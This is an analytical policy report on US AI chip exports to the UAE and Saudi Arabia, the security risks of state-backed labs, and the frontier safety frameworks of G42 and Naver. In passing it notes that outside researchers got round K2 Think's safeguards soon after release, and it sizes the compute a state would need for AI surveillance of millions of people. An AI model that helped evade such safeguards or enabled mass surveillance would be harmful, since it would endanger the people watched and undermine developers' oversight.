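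In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Its sources also mentioned a new corporate vehicle in the United States. They said G42 had made no final decision, and the company declined to comment. TNW notes that two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, already own shares in G42. No outcome had emerged by early December.

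G42 can also apply again. BIS has 30 days to decide and five more to notify the applicant, so if G42 applied by 2 March, it would get an answer before the deadline, provided BIS keeps to its timetable. Applying again would be much simpler than selling the company in four months, and nothing in the text prevents the commerce secretary from agreeing.

If G42 missed the deadline, it would keep the chips it has but would again need a licence to receive new ones, as Humain does. That would matter most for the other 4.8 gigawatts of the campus, since lenders would hesitate to finance buildings for chips that G42 might not be allowed to buy.

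### Saudi Arabia's terms

Saudi Arabia did not get the July upgrade. It remains in the missile group, has no list of approved recipients, and depends on individual licences. The Emirati list does not benefit the American companies on it when they operate in Saudi Arabia, so xAI needs a licence for chips in the 500-megawatt data centre it plans there with Humain.

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
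|---|---|---|
| Chinese equipment and partners | G42 removed Huawei equipment and cut ties | Not mentioned in the public approval |
| Security and monitoring | Controls in operation; a shared monitoring system planned | Required, but not described |
| Investment in the United States | Matching investment in AI infrastructure | Not mentioned in the public approval |
| American operators | Eight approved companies, with no time limit | Projects planned with xAI and Amazon |
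| American ownership | G42 must become American or reapply by April 2027 | No published demand; the state owns all of Humain |

Humain may need a second approval to complete its October plan. The plan covers about 27,000 chips, fewer than the 35,000 that Commerce approved, but Commerce counts in GB300 equivalents, and 21,000 of the planned chips are newer Vera Rubins. The other 6,000 are Blackwell chips, which leaves an allowance of 29,000 GB300 equivalents for the Vera Rubins. If Commerce counts each Vera Rubin as more than about 1.4 GB300s, which seems likely because the newer chips are faster, the plan will exceed the limit. Humain's earlier shipment would also use some of the allowance.

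The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, has asked BIS to say publicly what both countries' companies must do. Disclosure would be useful because the wording of the November 2025 statement could cover either a detailed inspection regime or an annual letter. Humain has published nothing like G42's account of its controls, perhaps because Humain has faced less pressure over China.

Leber and colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to seek terms like the UAE's, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to serve as a template. Congress may legislate first. Hancock reports that senior members of both parties called for chip controls in the annual defence bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026.

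### Do the conditions make the exports safe?

These requirements are most effective against smuggling. Nvidia sells GB300s mainly in racks of 72, so G42's allowance comes to nearly 490 racks. Each rack weighs more than a tonne, so moving even a few out of a guarded building would be hard to hide, and a working location check would catch it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that after Huang's departure Nvidia will probably also check more carefully how Gulf customers use its chips.

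Remote use is a bigger problem than smuggling, since a Chinese developer that can rent a chip through a company in Dubai has no need to smuggle one. Before July, the licences for Emirati data centres limited remote use. Leber and colleagues argue that these limits ended with the licences, and that the US government now has less visibility into what happens in the data centres and less legal authority over it. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, two of them (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) had said the test of the original deal was whether Washington used its leverage to minimise risk. A year later they could find no new Emirati security commitment and no visible concession on the country's relations with China or Russia.

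BIS has since closed part of the gap with its November 2026 rule on remote access, so the criticism is weaker now than it was in August. But a rule against serving Chinese customers works only if the operator knows who its customers are, and front companies are set up to hide this. G42 might detect from its logs a customer that used thousands of chips for weeks, but it would be less likely to detect one that spread small jobs over many accounts.

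Talal Al Kaissi, who runs Core42, called some of the commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His argument has some merit, because a company that wants its approval renewed in April has a strong reason to behave well until then, and Washington can watch it closely in the meantime. The argument is weaker for the period after April, particularly if the renewal has no end date.

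The theft of model weights is a separate danger, and it grows as American companies run their best models in Abu Dhabi. Researchers toured a G42 data centre for CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. G42 and Microsoft told them that its controls matched normal American commercial standards, and they found no evidence against this. They left open whether such standards can stop a determined foreign intelligence service in either country. A data centre in the UAE may be no more vulnerable than one in Virginia, but US officials can more easily inspect and protect the one in Virginia.

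Enforcement depends on staff as well as rules, since even a continuous feed from every chip in Abu Dhabi would be of little use without people to review it. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but the American Security Project says the bureau had layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget, after years of complaints that it was too small.

The conditions therefore make the exports safer than unconditional sales would be, but calling them safe would be an overstatement. The oldest condition, the removal of Huawei equipment, is also the easiest for outsiders to confirm. The most ambitious safeguard, the common operating picture, is voluntary and may not be running yet.

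### Is an American G42 still a national champion?

If G42 only re-registers in the United States, Sheikh Tahnoon would still control it and the UAE would still have its champion. If American investors buy most of the shares but leave him as chairman with the deciding votes, G42 would still count as state-backed under the ownership test, which depends on control. It would stop meeting that test only if the new owners could replace the management and redirect the company. Abu Dhabi could then still pay G42 to build Arabic models, but as a foreign contractor.

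If G42 became American, the UAE's sovereignty would suffer sooner than G42's status as a national champion. Semafor attributes G42's secure data centres to Emirati worries about the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that makes American technology companies hand over data in criminal investigations even when they store it abroad. As an American company, G42 would probably come under that law itself and have to answer to American courts, even though the UAE built it partly to keep its data out of their reach.

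G42 would gain less from American ownership than TNW suggests when it argues that this would convert a licence into a property right. BIS can amend the Emirati list, so American companies have no permanent right to their place on it. Anthropic's nationality did not protect it in June 2026, when the Commerce Department made it shut foreigners out of two models. Ownership would make an interruption less likely, but it would also give Washington more direct ways to impose one.

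Abu Dhabi could avoid much of this by splitting G42. A new American firm would own the chips and rent them out, while G42 would stay Emirati and keep the Jais models and its government contracts. The model builders would then have to use rented computers, but the Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon that way, on Amazon's.

The July rule also lets an Emirati government agency buy chips without a licence and without an expiry date, so a ministry could own a national supercomputer without involving G42. The ministry would have to be the actual user, because the rule excludes contractors, grantees and state-owned corporations. For a country that mainly wants to train its own models, this may be a better option than keeping G42 on the list, but it would do little for Abu Dhabi's other aim of renting out computing to the world.

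## Security concerns about state-backed labs

Critics of chip sales to the Gulf often use "security risks" to cover at least five different threats. Someone could smuggle the chips to China. A Chinese company could rent the chips while they remain in the Gulf. Technology could leak through a lab's staff, suppliers or investors. The state that owns a lab could use it for surveillance or war. An enemy could attack the data centre. Each threat needs its own safeguard. For example, a device that proves a chip is still in Abu Dhabi can't show who is using it or protect it from a drone attack.

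### Smuggling

A smuggler needs a buyer in a country where Nvidia can sell freely. The buyer takes delivery, then ships the chips on or hands them to a Chinese company's local branch. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in Malaysia without the licences they needed.

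Neither case involves a state-backed lab, and no published evidence shows that G42 or Humain has passed any chips to others. A small trading firm would suit a smuggler better than the two companies' large, guarded sites. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had exported more than a thousand servers with Nvidia chips to Russia.

### Renting instead of owning

A developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own. A Chinese company can send its code and training text over the internet to a data centre in Dubai, run the chips there for three months and download the finished weights. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Renting works as well for the company as owning, except that it has to trust the operator with its data and the operator can end the contract.

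Until November 2026, American export law mostly allowed a data centre to rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could legally ship to that company, unless the data centre's own licence forbade this. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power over a network, a view it confirmed in 2014.

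The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster, and also covers an operator that buys chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Stan notes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

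"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the measure of chip performance that BIS uses, at one data centre or across several that share their work. At 16-bit precision, this is 750,000 trillion operations a second, about the peak speed of 333 B200s. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 180 days, more than four times what Motif 3 needed but about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing in one place to train a decent model without anyone needing a licence under this provision, but far too little to train a frontier model. It could rent from many unconnected data centres, but training one large model across them would be very slow.

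The rule applies everywhere, so it should bind G42 and Core42, which can otherwise buy chips without a licence, as well as Amazon or Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. The threshold equals about 300 GB300s, less than 1 percent of the chips that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold. A Gulf operator therefore can't fill much of a new building with Chinese customers unless BIS agrees. Splitting the campus into several sites would not avoid the threshold if the sites worked as one network. Humain already needs licences, and BIS could write stricter limits into them.

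The rule, as Johnson quotes it, requires "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but front companies remain the weak point. Governments have some reason to help catch them, because Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements.

### G42's Chinese connections

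Most of the worry about technology leaking through people and partners concerns G42. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about the company's work with Chinese firms. *American National Security For Sale*, by Senate Banking Democrats, collects that report and several later ones. It is partisan and relies largely on newspaper articles, so the accuracy of its claims depends on those articles.

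| Allegation | Standing | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| G42 built its infrastructure with Huawei | Established | G42 says it has removed the equipment |
| G42 invested in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok | Established | G42 said in February 2024 that its fund had sold its Chinese investments |
| Chief executive Peng Xiao gave up US citizenship | Reported, and apparently undisputed | Not a charge of wrongdoing |
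| ToTok, a messaging app linked to Xiao, spied on its users | Reported from unnamed US officials | ToTok's co-founder denied it |
| G42's technology helped China improve its missiles | Reported from unnamed Biden-era officials | G42 had earlier denied links to China's arms industry |

The Huawei connection is most relevant to the risk of leaks, because a supplier's engineers may see how a customer's systems work and could leave a backdoor. Removing the equipment can't undo whatever Huawei had already learned.

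The sale of the Chinese investments is less reassuring. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees, was taking on G42's China fund. This satisfied a demand that G42 itself get out of China, but left the investments under Sheikh Tahnoon's oversight. In January 2026, with Washington's approval, MGX, which he chairs, took 15 percent of TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance kept a minority stake. MGX's stake doesn't give TikTok any chips, so it is weak evidence of leakage, but the approval suggests that Washington objects to some Chinese business ties much more than others.

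Xiao was born in China and studied in the United States. This is weak evidence of a security risk, because many engineers at American AI labs were also born in China. The missile allegation would be far more serious if it were true, but there is little public evidence for it. The Senate document says G42 supplied American technology, while the headline of the Financial Times article it cites says "UAE technology". Passing on American technology could break US export law, which might not cover Emirati technology.

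### Surveillance and war

The ToTok affair raises a different concern, about how a state might use a lab it owns. The app became popular in 2019 in the UAE, which blocked calls on WhatsApp and similar services. That December, the New York Times reported that American officials considered it a tool for tracking users' conversations and movements, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. The Associated Press reported, citing company records, that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder. Xiao had earlier run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati security company. These connections are better documented than the alleged spying, for which the public evidence is still mostly the word of unnamed officials.

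In the UAE, a lab's technology could easily reach the security services, because Sheikh Tahnoon is both G42's chairman and the national security adviser. A state could use a language model to read the messages and transcribed calls that its staff don't have time to read. The Technology Innovation Institute's speech recognition and Emirati dialect models would be as useful for this as they are in clinics. No published evidence shows that anyone has used Falcon or Jais this way.

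Limiting chip sales would do little to prevent a state from using AI to read text from millions of people. Suppose a state wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to read 20,000 tokens a day, or roughly 10,000 words of Arabic, from each of ten million people. At two operations per parameter per token, this would take 2.8 × 10²¹ operations a day. A B200 running at a tenth of its peak speed performs about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ a day, so about 150 chips would be enough.

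The American safeguards are meant to keep China out, not to prevent military or surveillance use by the UAE itself. The July 2026 rule lists the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces among the approved recipients. Some members of Congress have objected to arming the UAE for a different reason, citing evidence that it supplies weapons to the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan's civil war, which the UAE denies. An Emirati official could fairly reply that every government with an army buys computers for it, and that a state bent on surveillance could use a downloaded Chinese model instead. A state hardly needs its own lab for such uses, though owning one makes them easier to arrange.

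### Attacks on data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against the Gulf states. Amazon said that on 1 March drones struck two of its data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby, Fortune (2026) reported. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the strikes knocked out two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The article cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Banking and payment services suffered outages, Kahn (2026) reported.

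Accounts of later attacks are less certain. Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* describes a further strike, which Amazon had not confirmed, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta among their targets. In July the Guards claimed to have hit an Amazon site in Bahrain with a cruise missile. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and Amazon's public status page showed no change, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). Leber and colleagues treat the July hit as fact. They also write that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March. If so, the unchanged status page is weak evidence that the July attack failed.

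Iran has continued to make threats. A video from its Revolutionary Guards named Stargate UAE as a target. Pakistan's Express News reported in October that Iran was threatening to destroy American data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf if war broke out again, and CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* attributes the threat to the country's security chief. Around the end of November, Iran warned that attacks on American AI infrastructure could cause a worse crisis than the Great Depression (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*). The comparison is surely exaggerated, but Iran has shown that it can hit a data centre.

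All the confirmed hits were on Amazon's buildings, not on sites belonging to state-backed labs. G42 still has reason for concern, because the American operators that make its campus acceptable to the US government also make it a more attractive target for Iran.

The UAE now plans smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). These would work well for renting out computing power to answer users' questions, because losing one site in ten would remove a tenth of the capacity. They would be less useful for training a large model across all the sites, because losing any one could interrupt the run. If each of ten sites had a 5 percent chance of being hit in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit would be about 40 percent.

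The war also weakens the business case. Leber and colleagues estimate that before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. They calculate that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher building costs (excluding the computers) and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment would probably push returns below those in the United States. For the $30 billion Stargate UAE, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year.

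Keeping copies of important systems in another country would protect users better than reinforcing data centers with concrete. Amazon helped customers in Bahrain move to its other regions. But a government that wants to keep its data at home for the sake of sovereignty can't easily move it abroad, so it has to weigh the risk of physical damage to its data centers against the risk of losing control over its data.

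### The World Liberty investment

The US government has to judge most of these risks when it decides who gets chips, and Democrats in Congress doubt that it has done so impartially. In January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched this cryptocurrency company with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. According to the Senate document, the initial payments included at least $187 million to the Trump family's companies and $31 million to the Witkoffs. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

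In a second deal, in May 2025, MGX used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer holds real money in reserve and can keep the interest. Bloomberg estimated that a 4 percent return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

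The Senate Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the end of the Diffusion Rule, the approval of 35,000 chips for G42 and a $1.4 billion arms sale. They say these decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. In June 2026 they accused Trump of letting foreign financial interests mix with national security policy, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026), and in July they called for hearings.

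The White House denies any conflict of interest and says that Trump's children manage his assets. World Liberty has said its deal with the sheikh's company had nothing to do with chips. No court or official investigation has found misconduct. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report, points out that the July rule contains no evidence that the investments influenced it, though a rule would be unlikely to mention such influence.

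Some of the ten decisions are weak evidence. Ending the Diffusion Rule helped India and many other countries that had not invested in World Liberty, and Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same allowance of 35,000 chips on the same day as G42. The July upgrade, which came after the Senate document's list, is stronger evidence because only the UAE received it. Freifeld reported that the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. The administration said it upgraded the UAE because the country had helped in the war against Iran, which is plausible and could be the whole reason.

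The investments do damage even if they didn't affect any decision, because outsiders can't tell whether a decision was made on the merits or as a favour. Publishing the security conditions and inspection results before G42's approval comes up for renewal would answer more of the criticism than another denial would.

### Beyond the Gulf

Several of these concerns also apply to South Korea, Japan and India. Because these countries don't need a licence to buy chips, the US government knows less about what happens to chips there than in Saudi Arabia. The remote-access rule may have more immediate effects in Japan than in Abu Dhabi. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's Tencent was using much of a cluster of about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka, owned by the Japanese company Datasection. If all the chips were B200s, the whole cluster would be about 45 times the new threshold.

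Government use is also a concern in all three countries. SK Telecom has supplied a model for defence, and India's government may use the models it subsidises for any public purpose. But courts, opposition parties and newspapers there can challenge such uses more openly than anyone can in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. The World Liberty dispute involves only the UAE. Data centres have so far been bombed only in the UAE and Bahrain, although Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery.

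Theft of model weights will threaten any developer of a valuable closed model. Most state-backed labs have little to lose from it today, since anyone can already download Falcon, K2 or Sarvam 105B. In the Gulf, the main targets are the American models in local data centres, where the US government now has less oversight. The November rule also removed the Biden administration's special export category for model weights, so companies bear more of the responsibility for protecting them.

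A thief with access to the server holding a trillion-parameter model could copy it in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the operator limited all outgoing traffic from that server to 10 megabits a second, the same theft would take over 18 days, giving security staff a fair chance of noticing. The limit would barely affect ordinary users, because the text they receive contains very little data. An employee could bypass the limit by carrying out a copy on a disk, so the operator also has to restrict who can enter the building and who can read the files.

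South Korea has the most immediate reason to prepare, since it wants a model near the frontier and experienced attackers operate from nearby. In April 2025 SK Telecom disclosed a breach that exposed the SIM data of more than 20 million customers, and investigators later found that malware had been in its systems for years. The published budget for the frontier programme covers only chips and training data. Unless the winning company pays for security itself, the country could spend 4.65 trillion won on a model without separate funding to protect it.

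## Safety commitments and what the labs do about them

Besides protecting a powerful model from thieves, its developer has to find out what the model could help a terrorist or a criminal do. Developers' public promises on this subject range from detailed rules for holding a model back to general statements that safety matters. A safety commitment that outsiders can hold a developer to has five parts:

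1. **A named risk**, such as help with making a biological weapon.
2. **A threshold**, meaning the level of ability at which the developer considers a model dangerous.
3. **A test** that shows whether a model has reached the threshold.
4. **A promised action**, such as guarding the weights or cancelling the release.
5. **Someone who checks**, preferably from outside the company.

A safety commitment needs a test to show whether a model has passed the threshold. It also needs to state what the developer will do if the model has passed it, because otherwise the developer can find a problem and release the model anyway.

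A frontier safety framework combines several such commitments in one document. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, finds growing agreement that frameworks should cover risks from weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber attacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Forum also asks developers to explain why they chose their thresholds, which few do well.

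### Who signed in Seoul

The main international promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks, to explain how they would keep those risks down, and not to deploy a model if they could not, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). According to the same article, four large developers had agreed at the previous summit to let Britain's safety institute test their models before release, but three had reportedly not yet done so.

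AGORA's archived copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung, Cohere and Mistral among the 16 original signatories. Four companies joined later, none of them state-backed by the tests used here. No Saudi, Indian or Japanese developer is on the list, and neither are LG, SK Telecom, Upstage or the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI.

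In Seoul on 22 May, LG and SK Telecom joined Naver, Samsung and several foreign companies in a separate business pledge, which The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* describes. The signatories promised to cooperate with safety research institutes and to help people identify AI-generated content. These promises are useful, but the pledge sets no threshold for a dangerous model.

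At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Sarvam and other Indian developers joined American companies in making commitments on sharing anonymised data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Better tests in Hindi or Tamil could reveal safety problems, but the commitments don't oblige developers to act on any problems they find.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks which companies have kept their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had found twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

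| Developer | Seoul commitments | Frontier safety framework by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Signed | Published |
| Naver | Signed | Published; replaced in July 2026 |
| Cohere | Signed | Published |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Signed | None |
| Samsung | Signed | Only for AI that runs on its devices |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom | Signed the business pledge instead | None |
| Humain, MBZUAI, Upstage, Sarvam, Preferred Networks | Not signed | None |

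The Technology Innovation Institute could argue that its models are now too small to need a safety framework. It could reasonably say so in a short framework that explains how it would notice if this changed. MBZUAI's lack of a framework matters more, because it builds the largest models in the UAE and gives them away. G42's framework covers G42's own models, so it doesn't apply to the institute's Falcon or MBZUAI's K2.

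### G42's framework

G42 published its framework in February 2025, with help from METR and from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates such frameworks. The long extracts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show that it covers two risks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

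A trial could show whether beginners succeed at a biological task, so people outside G42 could test that threshold to some extent. G42 has much more discretion over what counts as "powerful" or "critical".

When G42 announced the framework, it said the framework also had thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks". But G42's online summary lists autonomous operation and manipulation only as possible future additions.

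Testing works in steps:

1. G42 first tries the model on public and in-house benchmarks related to the hazard.
2. If the model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have already found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too.
3. Otherwise G42 tests the model in depth, using careful prompting, fine-tuning and software tools to bring out its full ability.
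4. If the model has reached the threshold, G42 strengthens its safeguards. If it cannot prevent misuse well enough, it must restrict deployment. If it cannot protect the weights well enough, it must pause further development of the model's abilities.

The presumption in step two saves money, but it applies to fewer of G42's models as they improve. METR notes that OpenAI has already described some of its systems, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such a system is no longer a safe standard of comparison, so G42 would have to compare its models with a weaker one.

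G42 says only that models made for a particular language, such as Arabic or Hindi, "may be tested in those languages". It should commit to this testing, because its best-known model is Arabic. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Arabic, and English tests would miss this.

G42 defines four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security. At deployment level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably. At security level 4, the safeguards should withstand determined, state-backed thieves. But G42 has not yet written thresholds for the upper levels. It promises to do so once a model reaches an existing threshold, when its staff would already be under pressure to release that model. Only security level 1 allows an open release, so G42 should not offer a model that crosses a threshold for public download.

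The board that oversees G42's safety commitments consists of four company officers: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. They report serious breaches to G42's executives. G42 also promises internal audits, a yearly external review and a yearly transparency report.

G42's press release presents the external review as a check on compliance, but under the framework, as METR quotes it, the reviewer assesses whether the document is adequate and compares it with industry standards. A reviewer could rate the framework highly without checking whether G42 follows it.

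### Naver's two frameworks

Naver has moved away from the kind of promise it made in Seoul. Its first framework, published in English in August 2024 (NAVER, 2024), named two risks: loss of control, which the company defined as AI causing the "severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons.

Naver planned to evaluate its most capable systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance, roughly measured by computing power, increased sixfold. The sixfold trigger would rarely have led to an earlier evaluation, because even if Naver's computing power had grown fivefold every year, a sixfold increase would have taken about 13 months. Naver also never specified what the quarterly evaluation would measure or which result would be alarming.

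For misuse, Naver sorted systems by purpose and by how much they needed safeguards:

| | Low need for safeguards | High need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **General purpose** | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until safeguards are in place |
| **Special purpose** | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

"Do not deploy" is a real promise, though Naver alone decided which systems it applied to.

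Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) replaced the company's earlier framework on 7 July. The new framework covers services such as search and shopping agents, many of which combine Naver's models with other companies'. It is meant to protect users, the public and the businesses around a service from physical danger, economic loss and unjust discrimination. Services in the sensitive fields that South Korean law calls "high-impact" need an assessment before launch if they could do serious harm. Other services need lighter measures.

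Naver's text no longer mentions loss of control, weapons, the quarterly evaluation or the instruction not to deploy. Naver still checks whether a service meets its safety standards but does not commit to any particular action if the service fails.

Naver's safety governance has improved. In March 2026 it set up an AI Safety Center that advises the teams building its services, and its board makes the final decisions. Naver also promises to consult outside experts. Song Dae-seop, its safety policy leader, presented the new framework at a forum in Seoul and said the challenge had grown beyond making a single model safe (Lee, *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, 2026).

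Song has a point, since a shopping agent that spends a customer's money badly is a more likely problem for Naver than losing control of its language model. But Naver could have added rules for services and kept its old rules for models. The Seoul commitments cover severe risks from frontier models, and it is hard to see how the new framework still fulfils those commitments.

| Part of a commitment | G42 (2025) | Naver (2024) | Naver (2026) |
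|---|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Biological weapons; cyber attacks | Loss of control; misuse | Physical, economic and discriminatory harm |
| Threshold | Described in words | None | None; services sorted by field, reach and impact |
| Test | Benchmarks, then in-depth tests | Quarterly, content unspecified | For each service, content unspecified |
| Promised action | Restrict deployment or pause development | Withhold or do not deploy | Assess, add safeguards and keep evaluating |
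| Who checks | Internal board; yearly external review | Company board | Safety centre, company board and outside advisers |

### How outsiders rate them

The most detailed ratings come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, then at SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases like "we may consider" earned less credit than firm promises. The overall score gives equal weight to four categories.

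| Category | Anthropic | G42 | Google DeepMind | Naver | Cohere | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 17% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 18% | 21% | 7% | 5% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 24% | 27% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Governance | 49% | 38% | 12% | 18% | 7% | 20% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **24%** | **20%** | **10%** | **8%** | **18%** |

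G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It beat Google DeepMind only because of its governance score. On the other three categories alone, Google DeepMind would average 23 percent and G42 20 percent. The paper discloses that SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped G42 write its framework. This doesn't necessarily mean the scoring was unfair, but a company would be expected to score well after getting advice from the organization that later assessed it.

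Cohere, the Canadian lab and a borderline case, came last. It declined to cover self-replicating AI and some other risks, saying that research into them is immature. Naver's score of 10 percent is for its first framework. Its new framework would probably score higher on governance and lower on identifying catastrophic risks.

All these scores are for documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that a careful company may write little down and a careless one may promise a lot. They cite xAI, which promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. Labs without a framework are not scored, so the Technology Innovation Institute avoided a low score by not publishing the framework it had promised.

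METR's comparison is simpler, because it records only whether a framework contains each of nine elements. G42's framework has all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Naver's first framework has five, and the four it lacks include capability thresholds and security for model weights. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents, but the index covers only American and Chinese companies.

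### What the labs test

A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone who wants to cause harm, while an ordinary safety test measures how often it refuses bad requests or avoids offensive answers. A model that is able to explain how to make a pathogen but refuses to do so would pass the ordinary test, yet anyone who got around the refusal could still obtain the instructions.

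The best dangerous-capability test is an uplift trial. Researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one. Such trials are expensive because they need many people. Suppose the true success rates are 40 percent with the model and 20 percent without it. With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

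√(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20) ≈ 0.14

The difference is only 0.20, so chance could easily hide it. With 80 people in each group, the error falls to 0.07, and the trial would usually detect the effect. Many developers therefore start with written questions about biology or with hacking exercises, which cost far less.

No state-backed lab appears to have published an uplift trial, or even a full set of the cheaper tests, for its latest model. What the labs do publish is mostly about refusals:

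- **K2.** MBZUAI gave its early reasoning model, K2 Think, an average of 0.75 out of 1 over four groups of safety tests. The lowest result, 0.56, was for cybersecurity and data protection. Outside researchers reported getting round the model's safeguards soon after its release.
- **K-EXAONE.** LG reported how safely the first K-EXAONE answered harmful requests, partly with a test of its own based on Korean sensitivities.
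- **Sarvam.** The company described training its large models to handle adversarial prompts and risks specific to India. Its published results were about ability.

Developers have promoted Falcon, A.X and Solar mainly on speed, size and benchmark scores. Each developer tested its own model, and the tests provide little information about weapons or serious cyber attacks.

G42 has come closest to publishing a test of whether a model has crossed its safety thresholds. Its X-Risks Leaderboard, described in Fast Company Middle East's *G42 unveils frontier AI Safety Framework to strengthen AI governance*, compares models on risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Outsiders can use a leaderboard to see how G42's models rank against others, but they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold unless G42 says which score corresponds to it.

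South Korea's national competition gives developers little reason to do more on safety. Safety was one of eight areas in a benchmark worth 15 of the competition's 100 points, so it was worth less than two points if the areas counted equally. The four teams' overall benchmark scores were within 0.7 points of each other, so a team could hardly have won or lost its place because of safety.

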